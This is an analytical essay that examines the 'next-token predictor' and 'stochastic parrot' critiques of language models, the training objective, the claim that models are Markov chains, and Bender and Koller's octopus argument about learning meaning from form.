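The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B named the right orientation after four rotations 62% of the time when it could reason in writing, and at most 3% when it couldn't. A lack of layers can't explain this, because the small eight-layer transformers could follow about 110 rotations in a single pass. Qwen3-32B also did just as badly on two similar tasks that a single pass can handle in theory. It seems not to have learned to do these tasks without written reasoning, though a model of its kind might be able to learn. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, removing the written reasoning lowered open models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points, but nobody knows how many of those problems a single pass could solve in principle.

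So a sceptic who thinks the output procedure prevents a model from solving a problem should ask how many tokens the model may write before it answers. Producing text in a different order doesn't remove the limit. He and his colleagues point out that it also applies to diffusion models, which don't write one token at a time, if the number of rounds is fixed. The objection that chatbots understand nothing because they write one token at a time would not apply to Mercury, but few sceptics would accept that exception.

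### The training objective

The claim about the objective is true of how developers pretrain today's chatbots. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. He therefore rejects the common inference from this objective that a model trained on human text can at best become as capable as the people who wrote the text.

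His example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that has read a product can predict what comes next well only by factoring it. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a scientific paper by running an experiment and recording what happened, while a model has to predict the result from the description of the experiment. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses the example of doctors who write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

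In other cases, predicting a text takes about as much ability as writing it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a transcript in which a student asks a physicist a new question. A model that could reliably predict the physicist's answer the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist.

Yudkowsky is right about the objective. Mazor and colleagues write the expected loss as the entropy of the text, which measures its inherent unpredictability, plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Training can't change the entropy, but any improvement in the model's probabilities reduces the divergence. Nothing in this formula makes the loss stop falling when a model becomes as capable as the people who wrote its training text, so it's a bad argument to say that a model can't do better than humans because it was only trained to predict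 human text.

But a model trained on a demanding objective may not meet it. Yudkowsky concedes this about his own example, saying that GPT obviously won't learn to factor products of large primes. One reader of his post compared the situation to playing rock paper scissors when you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving a famous theorem. But if a program trained on this game wins only a third of the time, it has learned nothing, and we can't infer anything about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

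Training may also put little pressure on a model to learn a rare skill. Suppose one token in ten million is a digit in a list of factors, and a model gives each of these digits a probability of 0.1. Learning to factor perfectly would reduce its loss on each of those digits by 2.3, but its average loss by only 0.00000023. Models can still learn some skills that barely affect the average. Three-digit subtraction must also make up very little of the text on the web, and the larger version of GPT-3 learned it. So we have to test a model to find out which skills it has learned.

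Cao and Vempala prove a more general result about models that do well on the objective. They consider a distinguisher, a small neural network that takes a prompt and the next k tokens and classifies those tokens as coming from a real document or from the model. If a distinguisher did this better than chance, developers could use its outputs to adjust the model's probabilities and lower the loss. So if a model already has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger model would hardly do better, no small distinguisher can do much better than chance. For example, suppose the training documents consist of correct calculations, and a small network can check them. Then a model that meets these conditions must also write correct calculations nearly all the time, at least within k tokens.

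The theorem supports Yudkowsky's view of what the objective rewards, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. It applies to recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss, which ordinary training methods don't guarantee. The paper's limit on the model's running time also grows exponentially with k, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the paper's example about prime factors. A small network can easily check two factors by multiplying them, but a model that has to find them might need an impractical amount of time.

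Even a model that met the objective perfectly might not show everything it could do. Yudkowsky points out that training rewards a model for predicting human mistakes. Given a worksheet by a careless student, a perfect predictor would continue with that student's wrong answers. It might have to work out the right answers to predict where the student would go wrong, but its output wouldn't include them.

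### The internal mechanism

A model may therefore work out more than it writes. People who use "it just predicts the next token" to describe the mechanism deny this. They mean that the model has no plan for the rest of the sentence and no representation of the subject, and that everything it calculates concerns the next token. Researchers could disprove this claim by finding such a plan or representation inside a model.

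The claim doesn't follow from the training objective. When a transformer predicts the 500th token of a text, it uses results from earlier positions, so training on that prediction also adjusts the calculations at the 20th token. A calculation there may lower the loss by helping to predict the 500th token, even if it doesn't help predict the 21st. The claim doesn't follow from the output procedure either, because the writer of the menu entries thought of each one as a whole, and a program could match those entries word by word. The claim needs evidence about particular models, and researchers at Anthropic have found a model that picks a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it, which contradicts the strict form of the claim.

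### What the finished system does

The remaining claim, about function, is that the finished product takes a text and continues it plausibly. This describes a base model well, but whether it describes a chatbot depends on what post-training changes.

In instruction tuning, developers train a model on example instructions and replies chosen to show how an assistant should behave. The objective is usually still to predict the next token of each reply. Reinforcement learning changes the objective by rewarding the model's own answers for scoring well, rather than for matching the next token in an existing text.

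Suppose a model has learned the menu entries from earlier, and developers now give a score of 1 to "cold soup" and 0 to everything else. Reinforcement learning would push the probability of "cold" from 0.5 towards 1, and the probability of "soup" after "cold" from 0.2 towards 1. The model would still write one word at a time, and the chain rule would still hold. But its probability for "cold" would depend on which entries the developers reward, instead of estimating how often a menu entry begins with that word.

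*If Anyone Builds It* calls the new quality "steering". In its example, ChatGPT is telling a dirty joke. The model may be able to predict that the joke most likely ends with a swear word, but it will often steer towards a different punchline because its developers trained it not to swear.

Kelsey Piper's 2026 comparison in The Argument shows how differently a base model and a current assistant can respond to the same request. The text predictor on her laptop that invented political history was the base version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter" to her question about the president in 1880, GPT-2 treated the instruction as more text to continue and wrote about a question that nobody had answered for some time and a Mrs. Taylor who died in 1899. Given the same request, a current assistant wrote a poem that named Rutherford B. Hayes, though it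 had clichés and an uneven rhythm. Piper notes that her request probably has few or no close precedents in the training data.

The comparison is less informative about what caused the difference, because GPT-2 is much smaller than any current assistant and also lacks their later training. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, but she still says that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see in AIs comes from what developers do after pretraining. That seems too strong, because the larger version of GPT-3 could already subtract without any later training. A fairer test would compare a current assistant with its own base model.

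Piper also points out that an assistant can, on request, write grammatical English that is very surprising in its context. She asks how it could do this if it could only produce the likeliest next token. Her answer is that next-token prediction is an ability the model has, rather than what the model is, and that the model can also use this ability in reverse to pick unlikely tokens.

This example is a good reply to the claim that a chatbot can only repeat the most common phrases on the web. It doesn't show that the assistant's output procedure has changed, because the assistant still gives each possible token a probability and draws from those probabilities. Text that would be unlikely on an ordinary web page can be quite likely after a request for something unlikely.

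One commenter on the article insisted that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that "fine tuning shifts the distribution of predictions". This correctly describes the output procedure, and Piper's examples don't refute it. But any system that produces tokens with some probabilities has a distribution, so any training that changes its behaviour shifts that distribution. The commenter's description would therefore fit training that turned a model into a flawless mathematician as well as training that made it write only the letter a.

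Piper is right that a model's function can change, as Play-Doh's did when it went from wallpaper cleaner to toy. To predict something is to estimate what it will be, and after reinforcement learning an assistant's probabilities no longer estimate what comes next in a text someone else wrote. "It just continues text plausibly" is therefore a poor guide to how the assistant will respond to an instruction.

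The commenter's further claim that almost all the information in a chatbot is already in its base model could be more informative. If it means that later training only makes existing abilities easier to use, researchers can test it. A base model given a well-designed prompt and many attempts at each problem should solve nearly every problem that the finished assistant solves. If the assistant reliably solved whole classes of problems that its base model never solved, later training would have added something that "shifts the distribution" doesn't explain.

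## What "stochastic parrot" claimed in 2021, and the claims now made under its name

Unlike "next-token predictor", "stochastic parrot" was a criticism from the start. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase, also claimed that a language model handles words without any regard to what they mean, which "next-token predictor" does not imply.

### The paper and its purpose

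Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could become too big. Most of the paper is about the problems with building ever larger ones. They cited an estimate that training one model, including the search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They also argued that text from the web overrepresents some people's views, that nobody can properly document such huge collections, and that the race for higher test scores diverts researchers from better work. They advised researchers to collect only as much text as they can document.

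The paper was submitted to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in October 2020, according to Sánchez García and Gasser in *Stochastic Parrots*. It was presented on 10 March 2021, UW News reported in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). Bender's slides for a later talk (2021) list seven people who worked on the paper, but only four names appear on it, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. The introduction to the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* mentions press reports that Google fired Gebru and Mitchell because the paper alarmed the company. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" over "ChatGPT" as its 2023 AI-related word of the year.

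When the paper was written, few people used language models to write. A typical use was speech recognition, where the words came from a speaker and the model helped identify them. If a recognizer couldn't tell from the sound whether somebody had said "recognize speech" or "wreck a nice beach", a language model scored both and the recognizer chose the likelier one. In the interview, Bender recalls that she and her co-authors thought they were on "thin ice" in warning about machine-written text, because they doubted that people would want much of it. Demand turned out to be greater than they expected, which made their warning more relevant.

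### What the sentence says

The phrase ends a sentence in a section on why readers find meaning in machine-produced text. According to that sentence, a language model's output gives the wrong impression, because the model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from the text it was trained on, guided by how likely different combinations are, "but without any reference to meaning".

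"Haphazardly" is an odd word here. A system that follows good information about how words combine isn't putting them together haphazardly, and the same section of the paper acknowledges that GPT-3 could stay on topic for paragraphs. Perhaps the word only means that nobody intends to communicate anything by the output, but then it repeats the last part of the sentence.

The claim that a language model stitches together "sequences" of linguistic forms it has observed is also true of every writer if a sequence can be a single word. If the sequences are whole sentences, the claim means that models mostly copy, which researchers can check by comparing a model's output with its training text.

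The most important phrase in this sentence is "without any reference to meaning". Just before it, Bender and her co-authors write that a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. It "can't have been", they add, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. They infer what a system can't have from how it was trained, which requires a further premise about what such training can produce. For intentions, they rely on Bender and Koller's 2020 argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Whether a system has a model of the world depends partly on its internal workings, which researchers can investigate.

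### Counting words, and the claim that it is a Markov chain

The sentence fits n-gram models, which predict from word counts, very well. One that looks at the two preceding words uses this formula:

P(next word | two preceding words) = count of all three words in a row ÷ count of the two preceding words in a row

If "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "cup of tea" occurs 400 times, an n-gram model gives "tea" a probability of 0.4 after "cup of". A sequence that never occurs has a count of zero whether or not it is plausible, so developers usually have the model fall back on shorter sequences. Bender and colleagues mention an n-gram model of English, built for machine translation, with 1.8 trillion entries. That model really did combine observed sequences according to how often they occurred.

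Some people say that today's models are the same kind of thing, because they too are Markov chains. A Markov chain moves from state to state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. In the n-gram example, the state is the last two words. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that this also describes any model that writes one token at a time and can read only a limited number of tokens, called its context window. The state is then everything in the window. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one.

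A language model is a Markov chain, but its number of possible states depends on how much context it uses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model with a context of two tokens has 50,000², or 2.5 billion, possible states. A model with a context of 2,048 tokens has about 50,000<sup>2,048</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>9623</sup>. GPT-3 was trained on about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens, so its training data contained at most about that many different windows.

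Most possible windows are gibberish, so *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of realistic ones by assuming that only a few tokens can sensibly come next at each point. Even if only ten tokens could follow at each point, there would still be about 10<sup>2052</sup> windows, far too many for a table. For nearly every long text a user gives it, a model has no counts, so it has to calculate the probabilities in a way that works for texts it has never seen. Calling the model a "Markov chain" doesn't specify how it calculates them, which was the matter in dispute.

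The description implies that text which has dropped out of the window can affect what the model writes next only through what the model wrote while that text was still in the window. Zekri and colleagues also prove that if a model kept writing forever, the probability of finding any given text in its window would eventually stop depending on the prompt. They illustrate this with a tiny model that has two tokens and a window of three, and hence 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. At an ordinary level of randomness, the starting point stopped mattering after about 300 steps. With more randomness this took 30 steps, and with much less it hadn't happened after a million.

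None of this helps decide whether a model can multiply or understand a question. A calculator with finite memory is also a Markov chain, because its state is the contents of its memory and each state leads to the next with probability 1.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post that tries to separate the arguments made under the phrase, makes the opposite mistake. It claims that language models "are not Markovian" because they learn rich internal representations. But a model calculates those representations from the text in its window, and the definition of a Markov chain doesn't limit how complicated that calculation can be. The post does have good grounds to reject the idea that a transformer is a table of word counts.

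### How much models copy

"Stitching together" can also suggest copying. Researchers measure copying by choosing a length, such as five words, and counting how many of the five-word sequences in a model's output also occur in its training text. They need to do the same for human text, since everybody repeats short sequences like "at the end of the". McCoy and colleagues used a set of tests called RAVEN to make this comparison for GPT-2 and some smaller models. The models' short sequences were less novel than those in human text, while larger structures, such as whole sentences, were about as novel. But the models also sometimes copied very long passages.

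Copying can also compromise privacy. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got a language model to reproduce people's personal information from its training data. Larger models were more susceptible to this than smaller ones.

These findings are evidence against the claim that models only repeat their training text, but much weaker evidence about whether models understand. An n-gram model that has seen "cup of tea" and "of tea leaves" can write "cup of tea leaves" without having seen that phrase, and nobody thinks it understands tea. Conversely, an actor who recites a speech word for word may understand it.

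### Bender's defence of the phrase

Bender says "stochastic" means that the system parrots things back with random variation that follows a probability distribution, so she doesn't claim that models copy word for word. She gave this explanation in *Unsafe AI for Education*, when Eamon Costello, one of the interviewers, asked whether the parrot isn't creating something new all the time. She also said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. She said the phrase was meant to make vivid that language pairs form with meaning and that these systems produce only the form.

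This answers some popular objections. SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, points out that parrots make tools and can pick a lock that takes five steps, so comparing a program to one is hardly an insult. That is a good point about the bird, but it doesn't address the verb "to parrot". And if the phrase allowed for new sentences all along, showing that a model has written one isn't an objection either.

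Under this defence, very little that a model could write would count against the phrase, because copied text is parroting and new text is stochastic parroting. Bender could reply that the phrase was never a forecast of what models would write, and in the interview she does call it "just a description". But then no output can support it either, and it depends entirely on the argument that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning from it.

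The 2021 paper, by contrast, treated output as evidence about understanding. Bender and her co-authors wrote that the models did not really understand language, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data". If the right answers in a test tend to contain the word "not", for example, a model can score well by looking for "not". Researchers can remove the cue and see whether the score falls. This is a sensible test, but if a falling score is evidence that a model doesn't understand, then a score that holds up must be at least some evidence that it does. That evidence may be weak, since there could be other cues that nobody has noticed.

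### Are correct answers correct "by chance"?

Bender has also made a claim about correct answers that is much easier to test. She says in the interview that a language model is always working with "what's a likely next word", and that if the result is true or useful, "then that's by chance". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as saying in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that "you might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball", a toy that responds to any question with a random answer from a fixed set.

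Random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* gives an example question about which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell apart two quantum states that last for 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-8</sup> seconds. The shorter a state lasts, the less precisely its energy is defined, and for these two the uncertainty is roughly 10<sup>-6</sup> electronvolts. Only one option, 10<sup>-4</sup> electronvolts, is larger.

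Somebody who guesses has a probability of ¼ of getting each question right, so:

expected number correct = 198 × ¼ = 49.5

standard deviation = √(198 × ¼ × ¾) ≈ 6.1

About 95% of guessers would therefore get between 37 and 62 questions right. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that skilled people from other fields averaged 34%, or about 67 questions, even with web access. Experts with doctorates got 65%, or about 129. The best score on its list is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, or about 191, which is 23 standard deviations above the average for guessing. The probability of getting that many right by guessing is less than one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

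If "by chance" means what it means for a Magic 8 ball, the claim is false. If the model had seen some of the questions in training, that would be a good reason to doubt that the score measures scientific ability, but it wouldn't make the answers lucky guesses. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls the test "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models' scores are too close to the top to distinguish between them. That matters for ranking the models, but not for judging whether they are guessing.

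Bender probably means that a result comes about by chance when nobody was aiming at it, even if it was very likely. Someone who always repeats the majority opinion will be right about many things, but only because the majority is right about them. On this reading, developers built language models to track what people write, so the models' output is true where people mostly write the truth.

That is a much better claim, and it passes the prediction test, because it implies that a model should go wrong wherever a mistake is more common than the right answer. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Suppose 70% of the training texts with this puzzle give the answer as ten cents, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of text the model is continuing. A perfect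 next-token predictor would then output "ten" 70% of the time, which is what its developers trained it to do.

But developers no longer train models only in this way. SE Gyges lists some of the ways they score answers in later training: running code, automated theorem provers, multiple-choice exams and people's ratings. When "five cents" gets the higher score because it is right, training makes the model more likely to give that answer, even if most websites give a different one. Developers who train models this way are aiming at correct answers.

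The charitable claim is still useful, because it now implies that models should be more reliable where developers can check answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming, than where they can't. If the scores come from human raters, training favours whatever the raters approve of, including mistakes they don't notice. A model may also apply what it learned from checked questions to unchecked ones, but how far it does so has to be tested.

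Gyges argues that the change in training creates a dilemma for people who still use the phrase. The 2021 paper defines language models as systems trained on "string prediction tasks". Either its argument covers only those systems and doesn't apply to any leading model today, or it covers the leading models as well and goes beyond its premises. This oversimplifies a little, because developers still begin by training these models on string prediction, and the definition doesn't say that they may do nothing else. But Gyges is right that anyone who calls a current chatbot a stochastic parrot should give a reason to think that the later training makes no difference, which a description of pretraining doesn't do.

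### Seven claims under one name

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the phrase persists despite many refutations because it covers at least seven different claims, so people who lose an argument about one can move to another. The table lists the post's verdict on each claim, along with what the claim rules out and what would refute it.

| Claim | What it rules out | What would refute it | The post's verdict | Is the verdict earned? |
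|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Markovian:** the model is only a Markov chain over tokens | Direct influence from text outside the context window | Output that depends directly on such text | Dead | Only against a table of word counts. Taken literally, the claim is true |
| **Optimization artifact:** apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Steady success on problems unlike the training data | Accuracy that holds up when the problems change in kind | Ill or dead | "Ill" is fair. "Dead" needs tests on altered problems, not just high scores |
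| **Unreasoning:** the model lacks the internal process that reasoning requires | Whichever process the critic names, such as applying rules to symbols | Finding that process at work in a model | Ill or dead | Not in general, since it depends on the process |
| **Frozen:** the model cannot update its beliefs | Using new information while the parameters stay fixed | A model that applies a fact from its prompt to new questions | Dead | Yes within a conversation, but not for lasting learning |
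| **Teleological:** the model has no goals | Pursuit of an end that nobody gave it | A model that keeps finding new ways to such an end when people block the old ones | Ill | Yes for goal-directed behaviour. "Genuine" goals need a definition |
| **Social normative:** the model cannot answer for what it says | A model with the social standing of somebody who makes a claim | Institutions that hold models responsible | Caged and unkillable | Mostly. Better models can't refute it, but new institutions could |
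| **Spiritual:** the model lacks a soul, consciousness or some other non-computational ingredient | No behaviour | Nothing that a model could do | Unkillable | Yes for souls, less clearly for consciousness |

The post usefully separates the claims, and several of its verdicts seem right, but its reasons for them are less reliable. For example, it calls the "unreasoning" claim ill or dead, but also says that some versions are impossible to refute. The same claim can't be both. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom the post places in this group, thinks that reasoning requires variables and rules. Whether that version survives depends on what researchers find inside models and how well models handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who won't say what process they mean by reasoning hasn't made a claim that evidence could support or refute.

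The "frozen" claim also needs splitting, because using new information is different from retaining it. If you tell a model that a meeting has moved to Thursday and it works out that you need a train on Wednesday night, it has used new information without any change in its parameters. When the conversation ends, a model with fixed parameters loses that information unless another program has stored it. The post calls this a contingent engineering limitation, which is probably right, but the limitation remains until engineers remove it. The post is also mistaken in saying that Bender and her co-authors could not have seen evidence that GPT-3 learns from examples in its prompt. Their paper mentions "few-shot, one-shot or even zero-shot learning", which means picking up a task from a few examples or none. They describe this as retraining on very small datasets, although GPT-3 does it without changing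 its parameters.

The social claim has the best support in the original paper. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues propose distinguishing steering a model's output from having an intention to communicate by asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. That question is important when a company offers a chatbot as a source of medical advice, but it has little to do with how capable the chatbot is. A model could give better advice than any doctor while nobody was responsible for it. And as the footnote is worded, a company could meet the condition by accepting responsibility for its model's statements, without changing the model.

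Grouping consciousness with souls is too quick. Someone can believe that consciousness is entirely physical and still doubt that language models have it, for instance because they lack bodies or because their internal organization is so unlike a brain's. A better theory of consciousness could change that person's mind.

A more serious problem is that the seven claims leave out the one Bender herself puts first, that language models have form without meaning. The post mentions the argument for it in a footnote, but the seven claims are about other things, such as reasoning, goals and accountability. A model might reason well, update on new information and pursue goals, and a defender of the phrase could still say that its words don't refer to anything, just as a pupil can solve an equation for *x* without knowing whether *x* stands for a price or a distance.

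## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender's claim that language models have form without meaning rests on a paper she wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller a year before the parrot paper. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; "NLU" is natural language understanding), they objected to researchers who wrote that models such as Google's BERT "understand" or "comprehend" text. They argued that a system can't learn meaning from linguistic form alone. If they are right, their claim supplies the missing premise in the argument that a model can't understand because it only had text to learn from.

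### The definitions and the premises

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E contains the expressions of a language, and I contains communicative intents, which are what people use language to convey or get done. The relation M includes a pair (e, i) if people can use expression e to convey intent i. For example, someone can use "Open the window!" to request that a listener open a window in the room. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

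They define a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. Listeners combine that meaning with what they know about the speaker and the situation. In "Never ask two China trips to the same party", the conventional meaning of "China trip" is a journey, and the listener has to work out that the speaker means people who have recently been to China. Intents can also be about things that aren't physical objects, such as bank accounts, computer files or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind.

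With these definitions, the argument is:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. No system can learn this relation from data that contain only form.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning.

It follows that a language model can't understand language either. Bender and Koller use "language model" for a system trained only to predict strings, so the claim about training data is true by definition. They also say that the amount of text makes no difference. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that form alone can't teach the relation, which they defend mainly with thought experiments.

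### The octopus and the bear

In the best known of these, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left behind telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, which A and B find and use to send each other messages. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't visit or see the islands, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time he learns to predict B's replies very accurately. He still couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, because he has never seen the things that A and B talk about.

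O becomes lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. He does well while A chats about her day, since his replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he can't try the instructions. He remembers how B answered similarly worded messages about mangoes and nails, and sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this reply, but Bender and Koller say that she alone gives it meaning.

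Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means. He would now fail the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages, but the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

Bender and Koller also tried the emergency on GPT-2. When they typed A's plea into an online demo, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Their appendix uses a longer prompt, in which a man called Robinson shouts for help and a survivalist begins to answer. They printed five continuations without selecting the best. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store and later give the bear all the sticks. In another, he tells Robinson to put the sticks over his head, which will stop his heart and take away his fear. A third tells Robinson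 to fetch a gun, and a fourth tells him to strap the sticks to his chest and run. The last begins "#YouCanDoIt" and turns into a news report about a grizzly. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die.

Bender and Koller then had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

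### What the argument predicts about behaviour

That remark about arithmetic is a prediction, and it turned out to be false. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 did badly because it didn't know what the words meant. Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 was a small model and a poor predictor. If the lack of anything except text was the problem, larger models that had only text to learn from should have kept failing. But the larger version of GPT-3 got nearly all its three-digit subtractions right, while the smaller one got most of them wrong. Neither had any training besides text prediction, so the difference in size must explain most of the difference in accuracy. (GPT-3 saw examples of such problems in its prompt, but those were text too.)

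Bender and Koller could rightly reply that a pocket calculator subtracts without understanding anything. But they chose arithmetic because they thought it required a model to interpret language in an external world, "the world of arithmetic". If a model can subtract without doing that, GPT-2's wrong sums were not evidence that it lacked meaning.

The catapult and the bear are harder to judge. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often gave plausible replies to questions like how to build a coconut catapult, where Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail. Current chatbots can also give A more sensible advice about the bear than GPT-2 did. But developers have trained these chatbots on more than text prediction, and Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on text prediction. That makes GPT-3's subtraction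 better evidence against their prediction.

The bear story is also a flawed test, because B is on another island and can't see the sticks either. Anyone who helps A by telegraph only receives and sends words, and A has to match the word "stick" to a stick. O may be unable to help mainly because A and B had never discussed bears. If they had spent years exchanging advice about animal attacks, O could have passed on something useful without ever seeing a bear, as people who have only read about bears can. Whether O can help depends heavily on what the text is about, even if, as Bender and Koller can fairly say, the quantity of text doesn't matter to their argument. The web contains far more advice about bears than A and B's conversations do.

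They also expect O to fail because people constantly find new things to say, so he would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. He would have to if he looked up every reply, as Block's machine does, but he could answer new messages without a list if he had learned general rules.

### Whether one side of a relation can teach the other

Bender and Koller give a cleaner example using the programming language Java, where they take a program's meaning to be the function that turns its inputs into outputs. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without running any of it, and asking the model for a program's output. They admit that this test is "ridiculous", because nothing in the training data shows what programs do when they run.

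But some code does come with its results, because programmers write unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary. If a test specifies that the function "square" should return 49 when given 7, a model that can work out the result will predict "49" better than one that can't. Ordinary next-token training therefore rewards a model for connecting programs with their results.

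*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by William Merrill and colleagues, examines how much a learner can get from clues like these, in the form of assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions have the same value. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a learner can use assertions to work out which expressions are equivalent. If values depend on context, as the value of *x* does in most programs, there are languages for which no learner can always do this, even with unlimited text. Merrill and his colleagues accept that the training data contain only form, and show that what a system can learn from form depends on the language. Their result is about getting every case right, so it doesn't rule out a model that is usually right. But a learner could know that two expressions are equivalent without knowing what either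 refers to.

A more recent result concerns the speaker's intent, which is closer to what Bender and Koller mean by meaning. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure how uncertain a listener remains about the intended meaning M after receiving an utterance U. They divide this uncertainty into two parts, where C now stands for the context:

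H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that context would remove. Mandarin speakers, for example, often drop pronouns. Suppose "have chewing gum?" is equally likely to be about "you" or "she", and anyone in the room can tell which. Then the first term is zero and the second is one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Somebody who has only the words will guess right half the time, however much text they have read.

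Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which had a dropped pronoun. They calculated that no system could identify the intended pronoun from the line alone more than about 93% of the time. A simple rule that picks the pronoun in the line if there is one, and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. They also trained small programs to identify the pronoun from the internal states of six language models, and these did little better than the rule. Three of the models had also been trained on images, but this didn't help much, since they weren't given the video.

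This limit would apply equally to a Chinese speaker who saw one subtitle with no picture. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot normally has that. So the theorem limits how well anyone can interpret an isolated sentence, but it doesn't rule out a system learning from text what the sentence could be used to say.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't pick up German from it, and infants learning English can learn to tell Mandarin sounds apart when someone speaks Mandarin while playing with them, but not when they hear a recording. Children seem to need joint attention, in which they and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This is good evidence about children, but television has pictures as well as speech, so the Dutch children can't have failed because they had only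 form to learn from. And language models have learned to write grammatical German from text, without the pictures those children had.

In *ChatGP-why*, the slides for a talk, Bender (2023) asks adults to imagine how they would learn Thai in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food, but with nobody to talk to and no books that contain pictures or other languages. They could look for a translation of a book they know well, but that would use knowledge from outside the Thai text. It is hard to think of another way to begin, but that is weak evidence that none exists, especially for a system that can compare billions of sentences.

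Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give a reason to expect that text can reveal more than it seems to. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, because gravity produced those movements. Likewise, people's concepts produced the text, so a system may be able to infer something about the concepts from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that supports this. The researchers showed GPT-3 how a few spatial words, such as "left", matched positions in a grid made of text characters. GPT-3 could then use related words it had not been shown, even in rotated grids, though smaller models could not. The examples did pair words with positions, but GPT-3 needed only a few, which suggests that it had already learned from text how the words relate to one another.

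### Meaning, reference and grounding

Researchers have disagreed with Bender and Koller from the start. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues concluded that scepticism about future models' ability to understand language might be premature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

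Some of the disagreement is about the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes mostly from a concept's role among other concepts and doesn't depend on a link to objects. We would recognize a postage stamp made of glass, or one as large as a house, because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. People can also think about an "aphid-sized accordion", though none exists. If meaning consists of relations between internal states, we have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether it has meaning, because we can't tell from its training data.

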